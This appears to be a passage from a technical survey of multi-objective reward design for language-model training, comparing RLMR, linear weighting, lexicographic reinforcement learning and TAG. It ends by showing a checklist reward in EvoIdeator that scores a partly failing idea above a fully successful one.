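RLMR beat linear weighting on every measure here. It also did so on the other three models, except that a Llama-based model scored lower on ComplexBench (52.35 against 53.91). However, RLMR also discards groups that carry little information and samples new prompts. Without that filtering, its lead in writing quality shrinks from 0.80 to 0.21. Unless the linear baseline used the same filtering, most of the gain in writing quality didn't come from the penalty. Human judges preferred RLMR to linear weighting in 33.5% of comparisons, and the rest were ties or losses.

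### Strict priority between objectives

A lexicographic ordering gives one objective absolute priority, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines the best policy as one that maximises the first reward and, among all policies that do so, maximises the second, and so on. Unlike a constraint, this requires no threshold in advance, so the designer needn't know what level is achievable.

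When correctness has priority in the worked example, the policy always writes the long solution, which is correct 60% of the time. The concise solution is correct 55% of the time, and no gain in brevity can make up for the difference. If the designer tolerates a loss of 0.05 in correctness, the policy always writes the concise solution. At a tolerance of 0.1, it also writes the template 9% of the time, because only the template is briefer.

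TAG applies its priority to single responses instead. A wrong response never earns more than a correct one, but a policy may give up some correct answers to make the others brief. If correctness and brevity are independent, the concise solution scores higher under TAG than the long one when λ is above about 0.13. The lost accuracy in the Qwen and Llama runs is consistent with this trade.

Skalse and colleagues give two families of algorithms. One estimates the value of each action separately for every reward, keeps the actions within a tolerance τ of the best on the first reward, and chooses among them using the second. The other uses policy gradients to improve each objective, with Lagrange multipliers keeping the more important ones near the best level reached so far. Its update is a weighted sum of the objectives, and the weights change during training to maintain the order of priority.

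The convergence proof for the value-based algorithms requires τ to be smaller than the smallest gap between action values, which nobody knows beforehand. For other values of τ, the eventual loss on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is now the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 per action can therefore add up to a loss of as much as 1. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods for lexicographic tasks were heuristics without guarantees and could even fail to reach the goal. They propose a policy-optimisation method to address this.

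Writing a strict priority as a single number is easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, using a checklist of five primary and four secondary items, each worth 0 or 1. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, the reward counts all nine items, to give more guidance early in training. An idea that meets all nine items therefore earns 5, while one that fails two primary items but meets the other seven earns 7.
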